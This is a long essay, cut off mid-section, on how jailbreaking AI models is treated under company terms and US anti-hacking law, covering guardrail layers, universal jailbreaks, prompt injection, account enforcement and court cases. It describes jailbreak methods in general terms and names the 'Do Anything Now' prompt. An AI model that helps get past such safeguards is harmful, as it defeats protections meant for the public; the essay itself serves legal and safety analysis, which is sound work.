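# The legal status of jailbreaking AI models: safety research and policy violation

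## What an AI jailbreak is and which rules it can break

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give output its developer meant it to refuse. It gets past the model's guardrails, which are measures to prevent such output, including refusal training, automatic filters and account monitoring. The term comes from iPhone owners, who began to "jailbreak" their phones soon after Apple released the device in 2007, removing Apple's restrictions so that they could install software the company had not approved.

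Security researchers jailbreak AI models to find weaknesses before criminals do. Hobbyists do it for sport, and some people want an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. All of them may type the same prompt, which makes jailbreaking hard to classify legally. It can be a safety test, a breach of contract and, on some readings of the law, a crime, and few courts have ruled on it.

The doubt predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether American anti-hacking law covers a person who fools a machine-learning system without breaking into anything, for instance by getting a driverless car to read a stop sign as a speed limit. They applied the law to a series of hypothetical cases and found the answer unclear. They warned that courts would struggle to distinguish the stop-sign trick from makeup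 that defeats facial recognition, since both rest on similar technical principles. Researchers also could not always know whether a safety test might break federal law.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a bomb. It learns to refuse through further training, in which the company that makes it steers it toward some answers and away from others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behavior OpenAI trains its models toward and ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the operator (the business that builds a product on the model, which OpenAI calls the developer), then requests from the user. A shop can therefore tell its customer-service assistant not to offer free shipping, and the assistant should follow that instruction even when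 a customer asks for free shipping.

Many of the rules are only defaults. A user who asks for a realistic pirate gets swearing, because OpenAI lets users override its preferences about tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates such defaults from hard rules, which neither users nor operators can change. Getting past a hard rule is a jailbreak, while getting past a default by asking is ordinary use of the product. The customer who talks the shop's assistant into free shipping is in between, because he gets past the shop's rule but not one of OpenAI's.

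Refusal can also be partial. Under the *Model Spec*, a model may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms but must not give quantities, temperatures or durations. A jailbreak can therefore mean getting more detail than the model should give, even if the model never refuses outright.

Models are trained to refuse some requests, but OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A jailbreak exploits these gaps by putting a request in a form that training did not prepare the model for, so that the model does not refuse it.

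Developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of them. The company wrote plain-language rules about what it allows and forbids, generated artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7%. In the newer design, a check that takes little computation examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. That classifier evaluates the question and answer together, because a harmful answer may look harmless without the question. The newer design adds only about 1% to computation, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of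 harmless queries.

Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but it comes from the company that built the system and does not apply to the industry as a whole. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours in April 2026.

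As a slower layer after the classifiers, the company reviews past use for signs of abuse and acts against accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all three layers for a model with unusual hacking ability. In tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, which left about one in twelve for the other layers to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### What counts as a jailbreak

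When a model has several layers of protection, people can disagree about which ones a jailbreak has to defeat. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied this was a jailbreak. Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst uses had still worked. The company added that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

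That is a high bar. A user who gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse has bypassed a guardrail, even if the result is trivial. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the model returned after the US government had forced it off the market, allows for such cases. It sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unblocks an entire class of such behavior.

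CNAS defines a universal jailbreak as one piece of added text that works with many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow, or nonuniversal, jailbreak works for only one or a few. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal by this definition because it could get the model to answer requests about weapons, hacking and sex. CNAS's definition mostly agrees with Anthropic's, but they differ on a jailbreak that works for every hacking request and no chemistry requests. Anthropic would plainly call it universal, while it ranks lower on CNAS's scale than one that works across fields. "Universal" usually means that a jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and this meaning is more useful for law and policy.

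Making a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts, is not a jailbreak, though users often try it. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said it does not try to prevent this and publishes those instructions itself.

### Prompt injection, stolen keys and downloaded models

Prompt injection is input that makes a model disregard its instructions. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarizes a distinction by NIST, the US standards agency, between direct and indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the user types the input. In the indirect form, an attacker plants it in material the model will read, such as a web page or a file. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can also be used for phishing or stealing data.

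Legal writers use these terms more loosely. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for attacks that lead a model to disregard its built-in limits on content, which most engineers would call jailbreaks. Readers of the legal literature have to check which act a writer means, because the victims differ. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot acts against the wishes of the company that runs it. A person who hides instructions in a web page usually acts against another user, whose assistant then leaks a password or sends an email. This person may never have opened an account with the AI company or agreed to its terms.

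Stealing an account or an access key (the string of characters that identifies a paying customer to the company's computers) also differs from jailbreaking. The theft defeats the control on who may use the service, while a jailbreak defeats the control on what the service will produce. A thief may use a stolen key only to ask questions that the model normally answers, or may also jailbreak the model.

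Open-weight models need separate treatment. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A user can then retrain the model at home until it stops refusing requests. People often call this "jailbreaking" too, but it requires no clever prompt and doesn't involve a company's server. The only agreement that applies is whatever license came with the download. Most of the legal argument about jailbreaking concerns models that companies run on their own machines.

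### Illegal, dangerous or merely against the rules

Developers make their models refuse three kinds of output: content that is illegal to produce or hold, content that is legal but dangerous, and content that is legal but against company policy. Lists of jailbreak harms tend to mix these together. Kilovaty, writing in Lawfare, describes instructions for building a bomb, hotwiring a car or making meth, along with child sexual abuse material, as content that is "either dangerous or illegal". Dangerous content is not always illegal, however. In the United States, it is a crime to steal a car but generally not to own instructions for hotwiring one.

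Sexual images of children are the clearest case of output that is illegal in itself. Making or keeping a realistic sexual image of a real child is a crime in the United States and most other countries, and a user who jailbreaks an image generator to get one commits that crime regardless of the company's terms. The *Model Spec* treats sexual content involving minors as the only content a model must never produce, even when a user supplies the text and asks only for a translation. OpenAI's ban also covers fiction, on which countries' laws differ, so even here the company's rule does not exactly match criminal law.

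A jailbreak can produce output that is legal but dangerous. For example, a penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its network and report weaknesses, might ask Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. This is lawful and routine work if the client consents. Anthropic classes it as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block it because a criminal's request would look identical. The company wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and it expects to keep blocking such requests until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A tester who gets the exploit through a jailbreak has broken Anthropic's rules, but the tool is lawful. The danger is that someone without a client's consent could use the same prompt.

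Company policy can restrict activities that are generally legal, such as tailoring campaign messages to different voters. Sending one letter to young renters and another to retired homeowners is normal politics. The *Model Spec* requires models to refuse to write political messages that exploit the traits of a particular group, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars everyone from producing campaign messages at scale, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. A volunteer who jailbreaks ChatGPT to write the two letters has broken a rule that exists only because OpenAI made it, and that OpenAI could drop at any time.

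A user can also break policy without a jailbreak. The *Model Spec* lets a model write a persuasive speech for a general audience, so a campaign that openly requests hundreds of general messages may meet no refusal and still violate the ban on scale. The jailbreak itself can also be the violation, whether it produces a rude limerick or an exploit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. The main penalty they mention is loss of access, which the user can appeal.

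### Who acts, and what is at stake

Jailbreaking a model can lead to three kinds of legal liability, which differ mainly in who brings the case. The first is breach of contract. If a customer breaks the terms they accepted, the company can close the account and, in principle, sue for its losses. The second is civil liability outside contract, which requires no agreement between the two sides. Anyone with a legal claim can sue, including a stranger whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, and the defendant may have to pay money or obey a court order to stop. The third is criminal liability, where a prosecutor brings the case, has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. According to an analysis in Just Security, a crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, so the reason for a jailbreak can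 matter a great deal to a prosecutor and very little to a company enforcing its terms. Some statutes allow both private suits and prosecutions, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

### A student with a prompt

Suppose a doctoral student in computer security pays for an account with a commercial AI model. The student finds a prompt that gets the model to answer a class of questions it should refuse, such as questions about attacking software. The answers are dangerous but lawful to have. The student reports the prompt to the developer and wants to publish a paper about it.

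In variant A the student does all of this from the paid account. In variant B the developer has suspended that account, and the student opens a new one to finish the experiments. In variant C the student uses someone else's access key without permission.

The student's prompt, good intentions and the answers are the same in all three cases, but the student's right to use the service differs. In A, the developer had given the student access and objects to what the student typed. In B, it had already revoked that access. In C, it never gave the student that key, so the student would have a legal problem even if the request were harmless.

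## What company terms forbid and how they are enforced

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract. It usually consists of terms of service, which set out the legal relationship, and a usage policy, which lists what the customer may not do. The big developers all forbid jailbreaking in these documents, but they differ mainly in how a tester can get permission.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, forbid individual customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The company's usage policies separately ban unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic's *Consumer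 Terms of Service* (2025), the contract behind a Claude subscription, add a general ban on bypassing protective measures.

Google's terms for all its services, in force since July 30, forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" except within its own safety and bug testing programs (Google, 2026). Its May 2024 terms had the same clause (Google, 2024). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans getting around safety filters, but the company "may make exceptions" on educational, scientific or artistic grounds.

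| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automated querying | Individual customers may not extract output by program | Subscribers need an API key or explicit permission | No automated access that goes against a web page's machine-readable instructions |
| Reverse engineering | No attempt to discover the underlying components of models or systems | No reverse engineering of the services | None aimed at trade secrets or other proprietary information |
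| Exception for testing | Case by case, for approved partners | Prior authorization | Google's own testing programs, plus exceptions it may choose to make |

(An API key is an access key that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. All three companies give way on reverse engineering where the law overrides their ban.)

Meta and xAI have similar rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a downloadable model, forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks this rule, but it has no account to close, and the downloaded copy keeps working. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, told users in its January 2025 acceptable use policy not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team (a group that tests a system by attacking it) or otherwise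 had the company's approval.

### How much room the exceptions leave

Exceptions for research offer little protection to someone who has not asked for permission first. Google says only that it "may" make an exception for science, so a researcher cannot know before the experiment whether it applies. OpenAI says that customers may use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, but only "within these boundaries", and the sentence appears in a passage about training rival models. It cannot safely be read as permission for safety tests that the same policy forbids elsewhere.

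OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is also wider than a ban on jailbreaking, though the policy does not define the phrase. Someone who sends ChatGPT 500 plainly worded requests for dangerous information and counts the refusals has not bypassed any safeguards, but this looks very much like a safety test that OpenAI did not ask for.

Anthropic's policy allows security research when the system's owner authorizes it. A penetration tester may therefore use Claude to examine a client's network if the client agrees. Testing Claude itself requires Anthropic's permission, because Anthropic is the owner. The company also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which approved customers get adjusted safeguards. These programs let some professionals get the output they need without a jailbreak, but do not by themselves authorize attacks on the safeguards.

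Company terms sometimes let a developer get an output one way but not another. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed developers to lower certain safety settings where the use justified it, but prohibited attempts to bypass the safety features. A developer who used prompts to get past a filter was therefore in breach, even if the terms would have allowed them to lower that filter in the settings.

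The rules on automated querying also affect researchers, since a serious jailbreak study may send thousands of prompts by script. A student who runs a script through an ordinary chat subscription risks a separate breach of OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, even if every prompt is innocent. Paying for API access largely solves this problem, but the ban on bypassing safety mitigations remains the main obstacle. OpenAI's contract for business customers contained the same ban in 2025.

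### From detection to a ban

To enforce its rules, Google says on a help page, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the same combination. A jailbreak attempt can therefore attract attention even if it fails. However, Anthropic states that running into a block does not in itself indicate a violation, so a refusal alone should not count against the user.

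The companies have different thresholds for acting on a violation, and none has to convince an outsider first. Anthropic may limit or end access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI's terms require it to "determine" that the customer broke the rules. Google's terms allow suspension for material or repeated breaches, among other grounds.

Enforcement often begins with a warning. Google notifies users in the product or by email when it confirms a violation, and may restrict them after repeated violations. ConductAtlas noted that Anthropic added warnings to the list of penalties in its latest policy, though the company was already sending them. For API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to the level of violations across the whole account. If a university laboratory shares one account, one student's jailbreak experiments would therefore count against everyone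 who uses it.

OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises customers to avoid prompts that may produce disallowed content. This is sensible advice for most people, but jailbreak researchers can't follow it because their work consists of such prompts. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who had tried to make its new o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. Ars Technica reported that one recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed AI bug bounty programs at Mozilla. Figueroa said the email arrived after his red-teaming work. OpenAI told recipients to stop and said they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations. Its current policy now expressly forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards.

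Suspension is the next step, and it can come without warning. Anthropic may end a subscription without notice or a refund if it believes the customer broke the terms. Google promises advance notice and a chance to respond where reasonably possible, with exceptions for cases such as harm to others or a threat to security. But Google may restrict the user's entire Google account, which for many people includes their email and documents. A researcher would be wise to keep jailbreak experiments off an account that holds important work.

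All three companies accept appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, although some appeals may concern bans from before January. The figures cover everything from fraud to sign-ups from unsupported countries and aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show how many banned users were jailbreaking or how many of those were doing research.

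Anthropic forbids users from getting around a ban with a new or existing account, and forbids others from giving a banned user access. A professor who lent a login to a student whose account was suspended would also break the rule. OpenAI and Google address this less directly. OpenAI requires accurate registration details and bars customers from sharing accounts, while Google bars people from hiding who they are in order to violate its terms.

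### What a suit for breach would require

The last enforcement step is a lawsuit. All three companies have chosen California law for their US customers, so a company suing over a jailbreak would have to prove that a contract existed, that the company had met its own obligations or had an excuse for not doing so, that the user broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the company. The first three should be fairly easy to prove if the user clicked to accept the terms and the company saved the conversation.

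Harm is much harder to prove. California's civil code allows damages for breach of contract only if they are clearly ascertainable in both nature and origin. If a paying customer gets a model to describe a hacking technique, the company might claim the hours its staff spent investigating. It might also claim the cost of fixing the weakness, but the user would reply that the weakness already existed and the company would have had to fix it anyway.

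The largest loss might be to the company's reputation. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, tried to recover this kind of loss when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the platform and published reports on hate speech there. X said that collecting the posts broke its terms, and asked for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit. He found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and that it could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by the published criticism. X appealed. Breyer's reasoning does not bind other judges, but an AI company that sued a researcher over an embarrassing paper would have to address it.

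Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the customer agrees that damages from misuse would be hard to determine and that an injunction, a court order to stop, is the best remedy. The customer also gives up the right to demand proof of actual damage before a court grants one. Judges can still decide whether an injunction is justified, but the clause strongly suggests that the company expects to seek one. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days, but they make an exception for injunctions against unauthorized use or abuse, so the company can go directly to court to stop someone.

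Anthropic can also seek money from users under its consumer terms, which require them to cover its losses and legal fees arising from a breach, including an alleged one. Courts in California usually read such clauses as applying to third-party claims, such as a lawsuit against Anthropic by a victim of what a jailbroken model produced. OpenAI and Google put this obligation only on businesses and organizations.

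Suspending an account is easier than suing. The company needs no judge or proof of loss, and it can act the same day. Suspension also stops the conduct, at least on that account, which is probably what the company cares about most. A wrongly suspended customer has little reason to sue, because the terms cap the company's liability. OpenAI's cap is $100 or a year's fees for the service, whichever is greater. Google's is the greater of $200 or a year's fees, and Anthropic's is the greater of $100 or six months' fees. A doctoral student who lost a year of work could recover only a few hundred dollars.

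### Southen, OpenAI and the New York Times

The best-known suspension of a critic is Midjourney's ban of Reid Southen, an artist who works on films. In late 2023 he found that the company's image generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known movies. His prompts were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, and some asked for little more than a movie screenshot. According to a January 2024 article in IEEE Spectrum by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Midjourney banned Southen after he posted his first results, without refunding his subscription, and banned him again when he opened a new account and reported more. They wrote that the company had apparently tried to suppress their findings.

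Midjourney's position has to be inferred mostly from its terms, which it changed around the same time. It added a passage forbidding users to try to violate other people's intellectual property through the service, and threatened violators with legal action or a permanent ban. On that view, Southen was an infringer, even though he made the images to show that Midjourney could infringe and published them as evidence. If the rule covers him, it also covers almost anyone who checks an image generator for copied work.

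On August 1, 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, violating its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. According to Wired, OpenAI's tests had included Claude's responses to prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published the results of a joint exercise in which each had tested the other's models with some safeguards relaxed, an arrangement that few independent researchers could negotiate.

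OpenAI has also argued in court that a tester was really an attacker. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word. In a motion filed in February 2024, OpenAI said that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It claimed that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use.

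The Times replied in March that OpenAI's allegation of hacking was "as irrelevant as it is false". It said its investigators had given the model the opening words or sentences of Times articles and the model had supplied the rest. The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, had already said that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using the company's products to look for evidence of copying.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users, and dismissed some of the others. He did not decide whether the Times had hacked anything or broken OpenAI's terms, because a judge at that stage considers only whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true. OpenAI had used the word "hack" in arguing to dismiss parts of the suit, which did not require it to prove a breach or any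 resulting loss. The episode has very little value as a precedent on jailbreaking, but it does suggest how a company may describe adversarial testing when the results will be used against it.

### The case for a blanket ban

The companies' best argument against exempting anyone who claims to be doing research is that they cannot see intent, and criminals have every reason to make the same claim. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state got Claude to help them partly by posing as employees of a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

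This is a good reason to block the prompt and to suspend the account during an investigation, but a weaker reason to keep the ban once the company knows more. A student who has reported the flaw under a real name, with a university address and a draft paper, has given the company a good deal of evidence about intent, because criminals do not generally report the methods they are using.

The objection to these terms is that by deciding who may test its product, a company also decides who may criticize it. It can approve friendly researchers, turn down hostile ones, and set conditions on the work it approves. Even if the company acts in good faith, researchers who depend on continued access have a reason to soften their criticism. Shayne Longpre and others argued in 2024 that such terms discourage independent safety research, a concern that the companies' own bounty programs only partly address.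 The Southen case is the clearest example of the danger, because the company banned a user who was publishing evidence of its own legal problem.

On balance, the companies are right to forbid jailbreaking by default. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is harder to defend, because the most useful tests may well be ones the company did not want.

### The student's two accounts

In variant A, the student tests from a paid account without asking anyone. This breaches Anthropic's terms unless the student already has its authorization, OpenAI's unless the student is an approved partner, and Google's unless the student is working within one of its testing programs. At OpenAI it is probably two breaches, circumventing safeguards and testing uninvited. Reporting the prompt afterwards does not undo a breach, though it should help in an appeal. The likely penalty is a warning or the loss of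 the account. A company would struggle to win damages, since the student paid for the service, caused no obvious loss, and reported a weakness the company would want to fix.

Variant B is worse for the student. At Anthropic, the second account breaks an express rule, whatever the student types into it. At OpenAI and Google, using a false name would clearly be a breach, while a student who registered honestly could more easily dispute it. The company's point about intent also matters less, because it has already told the student to stop. The company would find damages no easier to prove, but it could more easily justify an injunction by showing that suspension had failed. The student should have appealed the first suspension or asked for permission to finish the experiments. Opening the new account may also be a crime, depending on what federal hacking law means by access without authorization.

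## Whether a prompt can be unauthorized access to a computer

A student who opens a second account after a suspension may have committed a crime as well as a breach of contract. That depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with people who broke into computers. The statute fits jailbreaking poorly because most jailbreakers are allowed to use the company's computer, and the company objects only to what they type.

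### What the statute requires

A person commits the CFAA's main offense by obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer, either "without authorization" or beyond the authorization they have. The U.S. Code defines exceeding authorization as using permitted access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The computer must be "protected", but that includes practically every machine connected to the internet, so an AI company's servers qualify.

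A first offense usually carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) points out that the CFAA's test is what information is worth, not how dangerous it is. Stolen customer records have a price, but the value of newly generated malware is hard to determine.

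Prosecutors do not have to show that the computer suffered any harm, and they can charge an attempt. To sue, however, a company must have suffered "damage" or "loss", and its case must meet one of five further conditions. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which the law firm Cooley lists among the elements of a civil claim in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Another is a threat to public health or safety. A company might argue that a jailbreak that unlocks weapons instructions meets this condition, but that argument would be hard to make against a student who had reported the jailbreak only to the developer.

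Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A jailbreak normally impairs neither, because the model's weights are unchanged and the next customer gets the same service. Loss is broader and includes reasonable costs, such as those of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost because of an interruption in service. An AI company's most promising claim would therefore be for the cost of the hours its staff spent investigating.

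A separate CFAA offense requires no access and punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. This is the part of the statute that could conceivably reach the doctored stop sign that Calo and colleagues worried about in 2018, since a person who fools a car from the roadside never enters its computer. To use it against a jailbreaker, a prosecutor would have to argue that bypassing a model's refusal impairs the model's integrity, even though the effect ends with the conversation.

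### Van Buren and the closed gate

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could commit the crime of unauthorized access by breaking a rule on how to use a computer. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) found that this split meant the same attack on a machine-learning system could be lawful in one part of the country and criminal in another. They expected the Supreme Court to choose a narrow reading of the law, which it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

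Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He used his own valid password, but he knew that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot get into a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a file, folder or database. An employee commits the offense by getting into a folder that is closed to them, but not by misusing their access to a folder that is open to them. Van Buren could open the license-plate records, so his motive didn't matter.

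The majority also worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people, including an employee who read the news on a work computer and possibly anyone who used a false name on Facebook. The government suggested that other limits in the law might restrain prosecutors. Barrett was not persuaded, noting that in its own policy the Justice Department said only that such prosecutions "may not be warranted".

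Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a car but takes it for a joyride. On that view, the student in variant A would be in serious trouble for using OpenAI's model in a way the company expressly forbids its customers to use it. The student would fare much better under the majority's test, because the student can access the model like any other customer, even though the terms restrict what the student may do with it.

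However, the majority declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can close one too. The digital rights group EFF found this odd, since most of the opinion points toward technical barriers. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to count only those, suggested that the footnote may have been needed to hold six votes together. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) called the decision a major victory for the narrow reading but accepted that it did not answer everything.

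On most readings, then, breaking a website's terms is no longer enough for a CFAA violation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already said so in 2016. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., agreed in 2020 in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a suit by researchers who planned to create fake accounts on job sites to test them for discrimination.

The Ninth Circuit read the CFAA narrowly again in August 2026, in a case about an AI product. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, sued when Perplexity did not comply, and won an injunction in March. The appeals court threw out the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser had sent every request to Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)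 quotes the court's concern that Amazon's interpretation could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using such a browser.

The Perplexity ruling is encouraging for jailbreakers, but only as a sign of how the court leans, because it did not need to settle the question of authorization. That question would decide the student's case, since the student sends prompts directly to the developer's servers and nobody would dispute that this is access. The court also said that Amazon could still enforce its terms as a contract. A data company called hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but it then lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

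### Is a guardrail a gate?

A company's guardrails might close a gate even if its terms do not. Kilovaty argues that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content, and that a user who knowingly gets past this code has gone through a closed gate.

Kilovaty thinks the law should treat jailbreaking like SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A website with a search box passes what a visitor types to a database. If the programmers were careless, the visitor can type a database command instead of a search term, and the database will return records that the visitor had no right to see. Kerr considers this unauthorized and illegal. Kilovaty's reason for treating the two alike is that a jailbreak also consists of words typed into a box that the owner meant for something else.

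Kilovaty adds that it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on the spot. This seems right, because on this point the statute requires only that the offender obtained information from a protected computer, and a chatbot's answer is surely information.

It is harder to say which version of the offense a jailbreak would be. Kilovaty called it access without authorization in a 2024 article and access in excess of authorization in a 2025 law review article. The second description suits variant A better because the student has a valid account. But after *Van Buren*, exceeding authorization means entering an area that is off limits, so applying it to a jailbreak requires defining the areas of a language model.

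Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, find liability arguable but uncertain because a language model has no clear equivalent of database tables, which an administrator can open to some users and close to others. The same weights produce a forbidden answer about explosives and a permitted answer about chemistry homework, and every customer's prompts run through all of them. The student in variant A has not entered any part of the model that other customers can't enter, but has got the model to do something the company did not want.

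Kilovaty's description of guardrails as "hard-coded" is also wrong for refusals a model learned in training, since no line of code defines the banned topics. Classifiers are more like gates, because they are separate from the model and can block a request. A court that followed Kilovaty closely might convict a person who bypassed a classifier and acquit one who got past the model's learned refusals, even if both got the same answer.

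Verification programs may give the companies their best argument that a jailbreak is unauthorized access. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for approved security professionals, so some accounts can get answers that others can't, which resembles a permission system. If the student had applied to such a program, been rejected, and then used a jailbreak to get those answers, Anthropic could argue with some force that the account wasn't authorized to get them. The student could still reply that approved customers use the same model, and that Anthropic has only told it to be less cautious with them.

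Under a further test from Kerr, which Kilovaty discusses, getting past code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". If Anthropic is right that Pliny used a common weakness against Fable 5, the model's refusals seem like a speed bump. The company's newer classifiers, which held up well in long testing, seem like a real barrier. Kerr's test would then have a perverse effect on research, because the experiments most worth doing would be the riskiest legally. Testers also cannot know how strong a guardrail is until they try to beat it.

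Kilovaty accepts that this distinction is hard to apply and proposes focusing on intent and on what the user generated, so that prosecutors would pursue only serious cases, such as those involving malicious code or sexual images of children. That would be a sensible policy, but it has little basis in the statute, which does not make dangerous content an element of the offense. It would also mean reading the law broadly and trusting prosecutors to use it sparingly, which the Supreme Court refused to do for workplace computers.

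Kilovaty's theory would make all three variants potential crimes, because the student bypasses the same guardrail each time. It would hardly matter whether the student was a paying customer or had taken someone else's key. Albert and colleagues' analysis leaves variant A uncertain and makes the other two depend mainly on the account and the key, which is closer to what the CFAA was written for. The student in variant A has probably not violated the CFAA, but a judge with no background in machine learning might well accept the comparison with SQL injection because it is easy to grasp.

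### OpenEvidence and its rivals

Courts have come closest to testing this question in lawsuits between companies that make AI tools for doctors. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers medical questions. Over attempts to get information about how the chatbot worked, it sued Pathway Medical in February 2025 and two other competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health, that June.

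The main target was the chatbot's system prompt. Extracting a system prompt is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, but it raises much the same question under the CFAA. OpenEvidence was better placed on that question than most AI companies would be, because a system prompt is a particular text that exists before anyone asks for it. That makes it the closest thing inside a chatbot to Folder X.

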